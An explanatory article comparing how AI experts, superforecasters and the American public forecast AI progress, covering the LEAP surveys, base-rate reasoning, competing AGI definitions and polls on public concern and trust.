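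In a third line of reasoning, some experts accept much of the trend but deny that the rest of the world will keep up. One expert compared the economy to global shipping, where a hold-up in the Suez or Panama Canal would cost far more than it does now if trade suddenly multiplied. Similarly, when AI makes some steps of a process very fast, the slow steps determine how long the process takes.

Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four for research and six for trials and approval. If AI reduced the research time to zero, the drug would still take six years. That is a speed-up of about 1.7, by the formula for automated research in the previous section with *f* = 0.4. A more capable AI couldn't shorten the research any further, so it would have to change how trials work.

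Much of the difficulty lies in steps that outsiders don't know about. As one expert put it, "Every job looks easy for those not actually doing it." Sceptics on the panel think that driverless cars, for example, need adjustments for each new region, sometimes down to single junctions, and that success in Phoenix is weak evidence that the cars will work in Boston. An expert who believes this could still forecast that driverless cars will make 20% of trips by 2030, if the companies adapt them to enough cities.

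Similar reasoning supports the forecast for jobs. Experts who expect white-collar employment to grow point out that earlier technologies changed office work without abolishing it. Those who expect it to shrink reply that AI, unlike those technologies, can handle the language and analysis that most office workers are paid for, and they cite layoffs at technology companies. The median forecast reflects both arguments, with white-collar employment growing at less than a third of its usual pace.

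This position depends more on the forecast for AGI than it first appears to. The expert who made the remark about jobs made an exception for "strong" AGI, but did not expect it by 2030. If AI could do every mental task in a process, most of the hidden slow steps would speed up along with the visible ones, leaving only physical, legal and political obstacles. Those may still delay AI's effects for years. But anyone who expects AGI by 2029 has reason to reject much of the bottleneck argument, so the company leaders and the median expert disagree mainly about how soon AI will become general.

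The experts' record on narrower abilities gives some reason to doubt their forecasts on this point. In the late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score within weeks, although this meant solving only five of the fifteen problems.

### How far apart the experts are

The experts' forecasts in the first table vary widely. A quarter of the experts think that AI-discovered drugs will bring in at least half the sales of new drugs in 2040, and another quarter think 10% or less. Experts also disagree about what recent progress implies. One thought that progress in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release gave no reason to expect rapid progress in the next five. Another found progress over nearly the same period "qualitatively immense" and took it as a reason to expect rapid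 progress.

To measure this, Murphy and colleagues took each expert's central forecast and the two ends of his or her range, turned these three figures into a full distribution and pooled the distributions. The spread of the pool has two parts:

total variance = average variance within experts + variance between experts' average forecasts

Two hypothetical experts forecast the share of work hours that AI will assist. One expects 10% and the other 30%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which is roughly how far off each expert expects to be. The variance within each forecast is therefore 10² = 100. The forecasts lie 10 points either side of their 20% average, so the variance between them is also 100. The total variance is 200, and half of it comes from disagreement between the experts.

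The real split is almost as even, at 49% within experts and 51% between them. So if the experts resolved all their disagreements, about half of the variation would remain. The exact split depends on assumptions about extreme outcomes, because three figures don't determine a whole distribution.

On work hours, the experts are less sure about 2030 than about 2025, and they also disagree more. The pool's standard deviation grows from 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 22 points for 2030, and the share due to disagreement rises from 35% to 47%. On drug discovery, however, that share falls slightly between the forecasts for 2027 and those for 2040.

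Some specialists' forecasts are far outside the range given by the middle half of the panel. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all predicted that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. Even the most bullish of them had previously given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because of the recent estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. The LEAP experts gave their AGI dates six months before that estimate came out, so their 2050 forecast doesn't take it into account.

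### Profession and employer

LEAP offers little evidence that economists are the sceptics and people in the AI industry are the enthusiasts. Murphy and colleagues compared four types of expert (computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers) on 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. With six possible pairs of types, that made 408 comparisons. Of these, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% threshold, while about 20 would be expected by chance if the types did not differ at all.

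That is slightly more than 20, but the comparisons overlap heavily. The same people answer every question, often for several years, so one chance difference can show up many times. Murphy and colleagues conclude that profession doesn't explain the disagreement.

They also admit that their groups are small, so their comparisons can easily miss a real difference. A randomly chosen expert forecasts faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time. By a rough calculation, a comparison between two groups of 70 people that differed this much would be significant well under half the time. But if the professions differed that much on every question, over a hundred comparisons should have been significant, but only 32 were. Economists may be a little more sceptical than computer scientists, but the gap is probably smaller than the one between the public and experts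 in general.

Experts' expectations may depend more on their employer than on their profession. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. In this tiny sample, researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies, though both groups might well call themselves computer scientists. Even so, 20 of the 25 named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so many of the sceptics must take the possibility seriously.

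*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Many of them presumably write software, which AI does unusually well, so they may not expect the same for other people's jobs.

This needn't contradict LEAP. Staff of the leading companies make up only about a quarter of its industry experts, so the other experts' answers could easily hide a difference between those companies and everyone else.

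## Superforecasters: judging AI by how often such changes have happened before

Advice to trust the experts isn't much help when they disagree as widely as the LEAP panel does. In the 1980s, Philip Tetlock found that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which made him wonder what "expert" could mean (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). A long-term study later found that political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolations, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Superforecasters do much better at such questions, partly because they start from something like the crude extrapolation. They were very cautious about AI in 2022, but their forecasts are now close to those of the experts.

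### How superforecasters work

To judge whether a government will fall within a year, a superforecaster first looks up how often governments of that kind fall in a year, which is called the base rate. The forecaster then asks how this government differs from the others and adjusts the figure slightly for each difference.

Starting with the base rate matters because the details of a case are vivid and often all point the same way. Somebody who starts with the corruption scandal and the street protests may well put the chance that the government falls at 80%. But the base rate also includes the many governments that have survived scandals and protests.

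Superforecasters also distrust dramatic stories because they often depend on a series of steps that must all happen. If each of five steps has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, even though every step sounds likely. The case for human-level AI by 2029 is somewhat similar, since it requires, among other things, that funding continues, that the trend in task length continues, and that success at software carries over to other work. The company leaders could fairly reply that there is more than one route. If success at software doesn't carry over, researchers may find another way to teach the missing skills, and a calculation that leaves out such alternatives gives too low an answer.

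Superforecasters also revise often, usually by small amounts. Bayes' rule gives the right size for each revision:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a forecaster gives a claim a 5% chance (odds of 1 to 19) and then sees a result that is twice as probable if the claim is true. The odds become 2 to 19, or about 10%. Five independent results of that strength would bring the odds to 32 to 19, or 63%. Five benchmark records set by the same new model are not independent, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

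Tetlock condensed his advice into "Ten Commandments". Dardaman and Gupta (2023) outline them in *Asking Better Questions* and recommend forecasting to organisations that would otherwise only react to each advance in AI.

### Choosing a comparison class

A base rate requires a comparison class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one, and it isn't obvious which cases resemble AI. LEAP asked how likely AI is to reach each level of Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale by the end of 2040. The scale ranks technologies by impact and is roughly logarithmic, like the scale for earthquakes, so each level represents a multiple of the impact of the one below. The following example uses invented counts to illustrate a real problem in estimating the chance that AI reaches at least level 8, the level of electricity and the car.

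One forecaster lists every technology whose promoters promised a revolution, from supersonic passenger travel to the internet. If two out of forty turned out to matter as much as electricity, the forecaster starts with a 5% probability that AI will too.

Another forecaster objects that people already use AI in offices and laboratories worldwide, while many of the failures on that list were never so widely used. She prefers to compare AI with general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine and the computer, which spread through most industries. Most of these eventually became hugely important, though some took many decades. If half of them became that important within eighteen years of becoming popular, the time from ChatGPT's release to 2040, her starting estimate is 50%.

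A third forecaster ignores other technologies and extends AI's own trend. The METR time horizon was about three hours in May 2026. If it doubled every six months, it would pass 3,000 hours, about a year and a half of one person's work, in 2031. Even if progress then stopped, society would have nine years to use such systems, so his starting estimate is 90%.

These three people could agree on every fact about AI and still start at 5%, 50% and 90%. All three reference classes also have defects. The list of promised revolutions is full of things that never worked. The list of general-purpose technologies contains only successes, because failures don't get called that. The trend tracks software tasks rather than importance to society. A sensible forecaster would probably blend the three. In the spring of 2026, superforecasters on average gave about a 65% chance of level 8 or above.

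Davidson tried to do this more rigorously for AGI, which he defined as a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. The simplest formula for an event that has never happened is Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* years of failure, it puts the chance of success in the next *m* years at

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

Between 1956, when AI research got its name, and 2020, 64 years passed without AGI. The rule therefore gives a chance of 16/81, or about 20%, for the sixteen years up to 2036. But in 1956, with *n* = 0 and *m* = 1, it would have given an even chance of AGI within a year.

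In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) finds severe problems with applying the rule to AGI. He replaces it with a family of rules that he adjusts using common sense and the history of other technologies. His central estimate is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, but other plausible choices give estimates from 1% to 18%. A "trial" can also be defined in different ways, and Davidson uses three definitions, as Epoch AI explains in its guide to the method.

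*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) compares AGI to one face of a twenty-sided die. A neutral first guess is 50% with two possible outcomes, AGI or no AGI, but 5% with twenty. The essay justifies using the die by arguing that AGI could fail or arrive late in many distinct ways. This isn't very convincing, because the number of outcomes depends on who lists them. An optimist could list twenty distinct ways to succeed and get the opposite answer.

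### The long view in 2022

In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, compared with 9% from only five domain experts. The experts' median falls to 3% when Hadshar, who analysed the tournament's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, also includes the tournament's other experts.

Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, while the wider group of experts gave 45.5%. For 2100, the figures were about 75% and 85%, so most superforecasters expected AGI eventually but doubted it would come soon.

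Superforecasters and experts also predicted when a single AI system would meet four tests, including passing a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to expose it as a machine and learning an old Atari game quickly. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046.

The participants worked in teams, and their written summaries show that they argued about which past cases to compare AI with. One team attributed its disagreement mainly to "projecting from very recent trends compared to taking the long view". Those who took the long view pointed out that AI had been around for about 75 years and that many optimistic predictions about it had failed. Forecasters with short timelines relied on the impressive models of the previous year or two. Another team conceded that its majority "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

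The forecasts for the far future weren't very coherent. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a median 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year up to 2070, but only 3% for at least one year up to 2100. These forecasts are inconsistent, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The experts made the same mistake, giving 16% for 2070 and 10% for 2100. The survey offered no rewards for accuracy, which may have made people careless. Still, a difference of a few percentage points in a forecast for 2100 probably means very little.

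### Where the two groups differ now

By the summer of 2025, the gap between superforecasters and experts had mostly closed. Murphy and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two groups on 69% of the forecasts in LEAP's first three rounds. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 26% and more on 4%. A randomly chosen expert forecasts faster progress than a randomly chosen superforecaster only about 55% of the time.

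The table shows some median forecasts from LEAP surveys between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 8% | 20% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that comes from drugs AI discovered, 2040 | 45% | 25% |
| Capacity of the world's largest data centres, end of 2030 | 86 GW | 92 GW |
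| Share of new hires at top technology companies with a year's experience or less, 2040 | 10% | 8% |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | 2028 | 2030 |
| Most of the panel agrees AGI exists, if it does so before 2100 | 2047 | 2050 |
| AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 70% | 62% |

Driverless cars are the clearest case of superforecasters expecting less. Superforecasters still expect the share of trips that are driverless to grow about thirtyfold between late 2024 and 2030, doubling about every fifteen months. Experts expect it to double roughly every year, which is only modestly faster but produces a large gap between the forecasts after six years.

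Drug discovery was the only subject in those first three rounds on which superforecasters were the more optimistic group. This may be because the question counts any drug that researchers discover with AI methods available after 2022, and such methods could be routine in most laboratories by 2040. A forecaster could expect a high share of drugs to count without expecting many more or better drugs.

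On several of these questions, superforecasters seem to expect AI to become capable relatively early but change the world relatively slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that their forecasts of deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 also depend less on whether AI progress is slow or rapid than the experts' forecasts do. However, the pattern could partly be due to timing. Superforecasters were asked about driverless cars and drugs in 2025 and about AGI and eight-hour tasks in the spring of 2026, and they changed their minds in between.

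LEAP also asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute that compares AI forecasts with a set superforecasters made in 2024. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected to the institute's description of them as "bullish". Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says that many who gave an early date also thought such a win would mean little. Many of the questions are about weather, sport and finance, where AI has better access to data. And if researchers test enough systems, one may eventually pass by luck.

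In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that the leading AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but its objection is reasonable. Even so, if the announcement is roughly right, the group that predicted the earliest date for parity was hardly too early.

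### Good updating or late correction?

In the spring of 2026, LEAP repeated its question about the Technological Richter Scale. Participants split 100% probability among levels 5 to 10. Multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results gives an expected level. The table shows the average expected level for 2040 among people who answered both times.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
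|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

If each level meant ten times the impact, a change of 0.39 would multiply the expected impact by about two and a half. In 2025, the superforecasters' most common choice for the likeliest level was "technology of the decade", with 38%, but in 2026 it was "technology of the century", with 43%. Most individuals changed their forecasts only a little, as good forecasters usually should.

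In the spring of 2026, the superforecasters' forecasts were only just above those the experts had made nine months earlier. That looks more like a late correction than foresight. Their forecasts of AGI have moved the same way over a longer period. Their forecast of an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2047, implies a chance of about 40% by 2047. In 2022 they gave about half that chance to Bostrom affirming by 2050 that AGI exists. The two tests differ, so the comparison is rough.

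A forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Someone who says 40% today but expects to say 60% next year should already have moved most of the way. A long run of revisions in one direction is therefore a sign that the forecaster is reacting too little to each new piece of evidence. However, one big surprise can also cause several revisions, and the XPT forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. It would be unfair to blame the superforecasters for not anticipating its release, though they underestimated AI progress in the tournament by more than the experts did.

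*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have also moved toward earlier dates, and it treats their agreement as stronger evidence. But these methods are not fully independent. Several XPT teams cited prediction platforms and well-known timeline models when explaining their forecasts, so a mistake in one method could easily spread to another.

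The forecasts of software ability are better evidence that superforecasters update well. From a starting point of an hour and a half, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage 3.5-hour tasks by the end of 2026 and the median expert 3.4-hour tasks, which implies a doubling roughly every seven months. At that pace, AI would manage eight-hour tasks around September 2027. Superforecasters expected this in 2028, which nearly continues the trend. The experts' date of 2030 requires progress to slow to one doubling every two and a half years or more, and the public's date of 2037 requires it almost to stop. On this question, superforecasters used the recent trend as their base rate, which some of them had declined to do in 2022. Even that may prove too cautious, because a new model had come close to their figure for the end of 2026 before the survey closed.

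In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, partly because the models seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of knowledge. Models then began to solve important open problems in mathematics. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) explains why he concluded that this reason no longer held and that AI forecasters were now close to top human performance. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has some interest in the new conclusion, but he had stated the evidence for his earlier view and changed his mind when that evidence changed.

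### From politics to technology

Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on political questions that looked about a year ahead. Over a year, most governments survive and most borders stay put, so "no large change" is usually a good first guess. In AI, however, the recent trend is improvement. Forecasters who still expect things to stay as they are will underestimate progress, though respect for statistics may help them forecast AI well if they drop that expectation.

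Technology may be easier to forecast than politics. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* notes that long-term progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been "impressively regular", even though individual breakthroughs are unpredictable. This regularity helps forecasters, but it also makes the superforecasters' special skill less necessary, since anyone can extend a trend line. Judging when a trend will change is harder, and a good record of forecasting elections and border clashes is little evidence that someone can do it.

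The XPT offers a limited test of whether short-range skill helps with longer-range questions. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the questions settled by 2025 and their views about the risks up to 2100 were all close to zero, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Someone who wanted to follow the people with the best short-term records therefore wouldn't know which long-term view to adopt. The accurate forecasters could still be right about 2100, and their skill could still be useful there.

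Superforecasters' skill is most likely to carry over to questions that have a published figure, a trend to start from and an answer within a few years, such as what share of trips will be taken in driverless cars. The question of whether AGI will arrive by 2047 has none of these features.

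## The public: slower progress and more doubt about the benefits

On most questions, ordinary Americans expect slower AI progress than experts do, and a smaller share of them think the results will be good. These views are separate, since a person can expect AI to take over most office work by 2035 and still dread it.

### How much the public expects to happen

Murphy and colleagues compared the LEAP public with the experts on the same 68 forecasts they used to compare the professions. The public expected significantly less progress on 71% of them and significantly more on 21%. The table shows some of the answers, along with answers to a later LEAP question about harm. The figures are medians, except those for AI's importance, which are averages.

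| Forecast | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 10% | 18% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 12% | 20% |
| Best AI score by 2031 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 50% | 75% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that comes from drugs AI discovered, 2027 | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| The same share in 2040 | 15% | 25% |
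| Chance that AI matters at least as much as electricity by 2040 | 43% | 63% |
| Chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 35% | 62% |

The public still expects large changes. Its forecast for driverless cars is higher than the superforecasters' 8% and implies that their share of trips will grow more than fortyfold in six years. Public and expert forecasts also overlap a good deal. A quarter of the public forecast 29% of trips or more, well above the median expert's forecast.

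On drug discovery, the public expected more progress than the experts did for 2027 and less for 2040. This question accounts for four of the roughly fourteen forecasts on which the public expected more progress. Drug trials take so long that very few drugs discovered with recent AI could be on sale by 2027, but most people have no reason to know how long trials take.

The public's forecasts of AI's software ability are also close to the experts' in the short term but more conservative further out. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the public expected AI to manage three-hour software tasks by the end of the year, only slightly shorter than the tasks experts expected it to manage. But the public didn't expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks until 2037, seven years later than the experts did.

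A straight line from 1.5 hours in April 2026 through 3 hours in December reaches eight hours in the first half of 2029, so people's frequent mistake of extending exponential growth in a straight line can't explain such a late date. Either the public expects progress to nearly stop, or many participants answered the two questions without comparing them.

The public's average answer for "rapid" progress by 2030 was 26%, against 23% for the experts, but this is weak evidence that the public expects faster progress than the experts do. The answers are predictions of how a panel will vote, and titotal argues that many participants probably misread the question.

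Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the public's slow forecasts. Murphy and colleagues had accuracy scores from earlier studies for some of these participants and checked whether the better forecasters gave different answers. The correlations were weak, and on driverless cars and drug discovery the less accurate people expected faster progress, so removing them would widen the gap with the experts on those questions. The public as a whole may still be less reliable, since *Assessing near-term accuracy* reports that both experts and superforecasters clearly beat a comparison group of educated members of the public in the XPT.

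### A lower forecast of harm, but more worry

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on risks, the public gives a 35% chance of a major AI-driven harm event, half the superforecasters' 70%. This fits the public's slower forecasts of progress, because AI has fewer chances to disrupt hospitals and power grids if they rely on it less. People who know AI mainly as a chatbot may also not think of errors in critical infrastructure.

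Opinion polls seem to show the opposite. In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 35% of US adults thought AI was likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years, compared with 20% of experts.

The two 35% figures measure different things. LEAP's is the median probability that respondents gave, while Pew's is the share of people who chose a particular answer. Pew also let people decide what "major harm" meant, and someone who counts mass unemployment will agree more readily than someone who thinks only of deaths. LEAP set a specific and fairly low threshold, which one bad train crash could meet. An expert who expects an expensive computer failure before 2050 could, without contradiction, give LEAP a high number and tell Pew that major harm to humans is unlikely.

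People can worry about a disaster without expecting it. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans said in September 2026 that they were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival. This figure doesn't show how many of them think such a disaster is probable. The report adds that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about this threat.

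### Whether the public expects to like the results

LEAP also asked participants whether AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. 42.0% of the public, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters said it would. Superforecasters were the most optimistic about AI's effect, even though they expect slightly less progress than experts overall.

The size of the gap between experts and the public depends on the subject. Nearly three-quarters of experts but under half of the public thought AI would make people better at solving problems. Most experts (58.3%) also thought it would make people better at making difficult decisions, while the public was split almost evenly between better (36.9%) and worse (39%). About two-thirds of both groups thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

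Pew's survey, which collected the public's answers in 2024, found much larger differences.

| Expectation for the next 20 years | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the US | 17% | 56% |
| AI will be good for medical care | 44% | 84% |
| AI will be good for how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| AI will be good for elections | 9% | 11% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to make people more productive | 17% | 74% |
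| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |

The public's answers on jobs and productivity seem inconsistent, since employers would have less reason to cut jobs if AI didn't make workers more productive. One possible explanation is that companies can save money by replacing telephone staff with a cheaper chatbot, even if customers get worse service. The wording matters too, since "fewer jobs" could mean 1% fewer or 50% fewer, while the 17% includes only people who thought higher productivity was extremely or very likely.

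Most of Pew's experts were men, and 63% of the men were positive about AI, compared with 36% of the women. With equal numbers of men and women, about 50% of the experts would still have been positive, so the gender imbalance explains little of the gap with the public.

The experts' answers in the two surveys nearly match, at 57.5% and 56%, but the public's answers are far apart, at 42% in LEAP and 17% in the other survey. The public didn't become friendlier to AI between the surveys, so a likelier reason is that most of LEAP's public participants had already taken part in demanding research projects lasting several weeks. Weighting their answers can't make people who enjoy forecasting studies representative of Americans in general. LEAP's gap of about 15 percentage points therefore probably understates how far the experts are from the public on this question. The tests behind the 71% and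 21% figures don't use the weights.

### The newest polls, and other countries

Americans have become more worried about AI since 2021. In June 2026, 52% said that AI's growing role in everyday life made them feel more concern than excitement, compared with 37% five years earlier, and only 9% felt more excitement than concern, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. Most of the rise came between 2022 and 2023. The 2025 figure was 50%, and the latest survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so the change since 2025 could be noise.

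Fear of job losses is still growing. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%.

Survey results depend heavily on which answers people can choose from. Roser (2026) compares five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and points out that many people take a middle answer when there is one, as 37% did in Pew's survey. When there isn't one, some of them choose the positive side. In an October 2026 poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026), 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 42% called it good.

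That 42% happens to equal the LEAP public's figure, so the different answer options could in principle explain the gap between LEAP and Pew, even if the public held the same views in both surveys. But the experts' figure barely changed, although a quarter of them chose "equally positive and negative" or something close to it in Pew's survey, and the change in options should have moved their figure too. The finding that negative views outnumber positive ones is much safer than any single percentage, because it holds in all five of Roser's surveys.

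An AP-NORC poll found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, according to Scripps News' October 2026 report, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow development rather than stop it, and that they are optimistic about scientific advances.

Americans may also be unusually concerned about AI. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew has surveyed. Many people there can use the same chatbots, so the technology alone doesn't explain American attitudes. Lower concern doesn't necessarily mean that people in those countries expect faster progress, and LEAP's forecasts can't show whether they do because its public sample is entirely American.

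### The public's case

The public's one advantage over the experts is that it does most of the jobs in question. A nurse or a warehouse manager knows which parts of the work never appear in a job description and how long the last computer system took to install. That knowledge helps predict how fast employers will adopt AI, but not what the next model will be able to do.

The public's forecast for work hours looks quite reasonable. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 38% of employed adults told Pew in February 2026 that they used chatbots for tasks at work. If that share stayed the same and these people worked average hours, AI would have to assist with about a quarter of their working time to reach the public's forecast of 10%, and almost half to reach the experts' 18%. More people will probably start using it by 2030, so 18% is possible, but it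 would require a big change in how people spend their day.

The record of past promises also gives the public some reason to expect slower progress. People who believed the 2010s forecasts of driverless cars waited a long time. Even people who can't judge the technical arguments can notice that products tend to arrive later than announced, and discount the next announcement. Some of the LEAP experts reason this way too.

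This rule works badly once a technology arrives. Someone who kept discounting promises about driverless cars would have missed Waymo's recent growth. It also discounts all promises equally, even though language models have often improved faster than independent forecasters expected.

The best argument for the public's doubt about the benefits is that some people may not receive them. Suppose ten people have equal incomes, and AI raises nine of those incomes by 10% and halves the tenth. Total income rises by 4%, which an economist might call a positive effect. But someone who doesn't know whether they will be the tenth person could reasonably not want this to happen, especially if they have a mortgage to pay. Experts and the public could therefore agree entirely about what AI will do and still disagree about whether it is good.

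The experts' forecasts give this argument some support. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on benefits, LEAP forecasters mostly expected average global life satisfaction to rise only slightly, from 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, whether AI progress is slow or rapid. Many of them doubted that people would share the new wealth widely, and some expected AI to cause a "crisis in human purpose". If AI brings much longer lives and more money but hardly any more satisfaction, the public has some reason not to be excited about it.

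However, life satisfaction is a poor measure of some benefits. If a new drug saves someone from dying of malaria, that person gains enormously, but average life satisfaction might not change at all. The public's case for doubt is also stronger on jobs than on medicine, and people seem to recognise this, since Pew found the public most hopeful about medical care.

### Personal use, news coverage and trust

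Unfamiliarity alone does not seem to explain why people dislike AI. The share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, although Pew changed the question slightly. Over the same period, concern about AI hardly moved and the fear of job losses grew. Young adults use chatbots more than older people do, yet 48% of those under 30 expect AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 or over.

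People who use chatbots generally find them helpful. Thirty percent of all adults, or about three-fifths of users, told Pew that chatbots help their productivity, and only 5% of adults said they hurt it. So people can like chatbots and still fear what they will do to the country. The comparison between age groups is limited, because young people may have other reasons for pessimism, such as looking for a first job, and users within each age group could still be more positive than non-users.

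The evidence on news coverage is only indirect. Concern rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, but people were both reading about chatbots and trying them then, so we can't tell from the timing which of the two raised concern. Americans are more negative about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. In February 2026, 40% expected the effect on society to be negative and 16% positive, while for their own lives the figures were 31% and 23%. We would expect this gap if people judged their own lives from experience and the country from the news, but also if people with secure jobs worried about everyone else.

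News about AI disasters can't easily explain the LEAP forecasts. If alarming stories strongly affected people's estimates, we would expect the public to give a higher chance of a major harm event than the experts do, but it gives a much lower one.

Distrust of institutions may better explain the public's doubts about benefits. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten were not confident that companies would develop and use it responsibly. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Workers who lose their jobs depend largely on governments and employers for help, so people who distrust both have good reason to expect the gains to go to others.

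But a low opinion of the government isn't specific to AI. Democrats have recently become more sceptical than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI, which suggests that people's answers partly reflect who is in power. Distrust and pessimism are both common in these surveys, but the surveys don't show that one causes the other.

Distrust might also help explain the slow forecasts, because people who distrust AI companies will discount their promises, and people who distrust AI itself may decline to use it. In Pew's 2025 report, 63% of adults said AI would never reach the point where they would trust it to make important decisions for them. If they mean it, some of the public's low forecasts partly reflect how people intend to act. Driverless taxis, for example, will spread more slowly if passengers refuse to ride in them. Yet by February 2026 one adult in five was using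 chatbots for medical advice, so some of them may change their minds.

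## Are the groups answering the same question?

Differences in the questions may explain some of the gaps between the groups, but several remain when everyone gets the same question. Changes in wording have moved AI researchers' forecasts by decades. Similarly, if Sam Altman and the median LEAP expert mean different things by AGI, one can expect it by 2029 and the other in 2050 without disagreeing about what will happen.

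### Competing definitions of AGI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI or something close to it. OpenAI's founding charter refers to "most economically valuable work" but doesn't specify what counts as "most". Another definition covers any AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, whatever its abilities. One research team turned AGI into a score, using tests that psychologists developed for people. On that scale, GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%.

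The table compares some of the targets that people have given dates for.

| Target | Work covered | Standard | Must it be on sale? | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Human level or better | No | None stated |
| Anthropic's forecast for 2027 | Most intellectual disciplines | Nobel Prize winners | No | None stated |
| Hassabis's AGI | Everything the human mind can do | Could work out general relativity from what people knew in 1911 | No | None stated |
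| High-level machine intelligence (Grace and colleagues) | Every task, including physical ones | Better than human workers | No, only feasible | Cheaper than human workers |
| LEAP's AGI | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a 90th-percentile professional | Yes | Five times the cost of human labour |
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | AI research | A company would rather lose all its human researchers than the AI | No | None stated |

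For the narrower tasks in their survey, Grace and colleagues told respondents that a task was "feasible" if one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to. This is a loose standard, because an ability could count before anybody had built it. In LEAP, the system has to be on sale, and more than half the panel has to agree that it qualifies.

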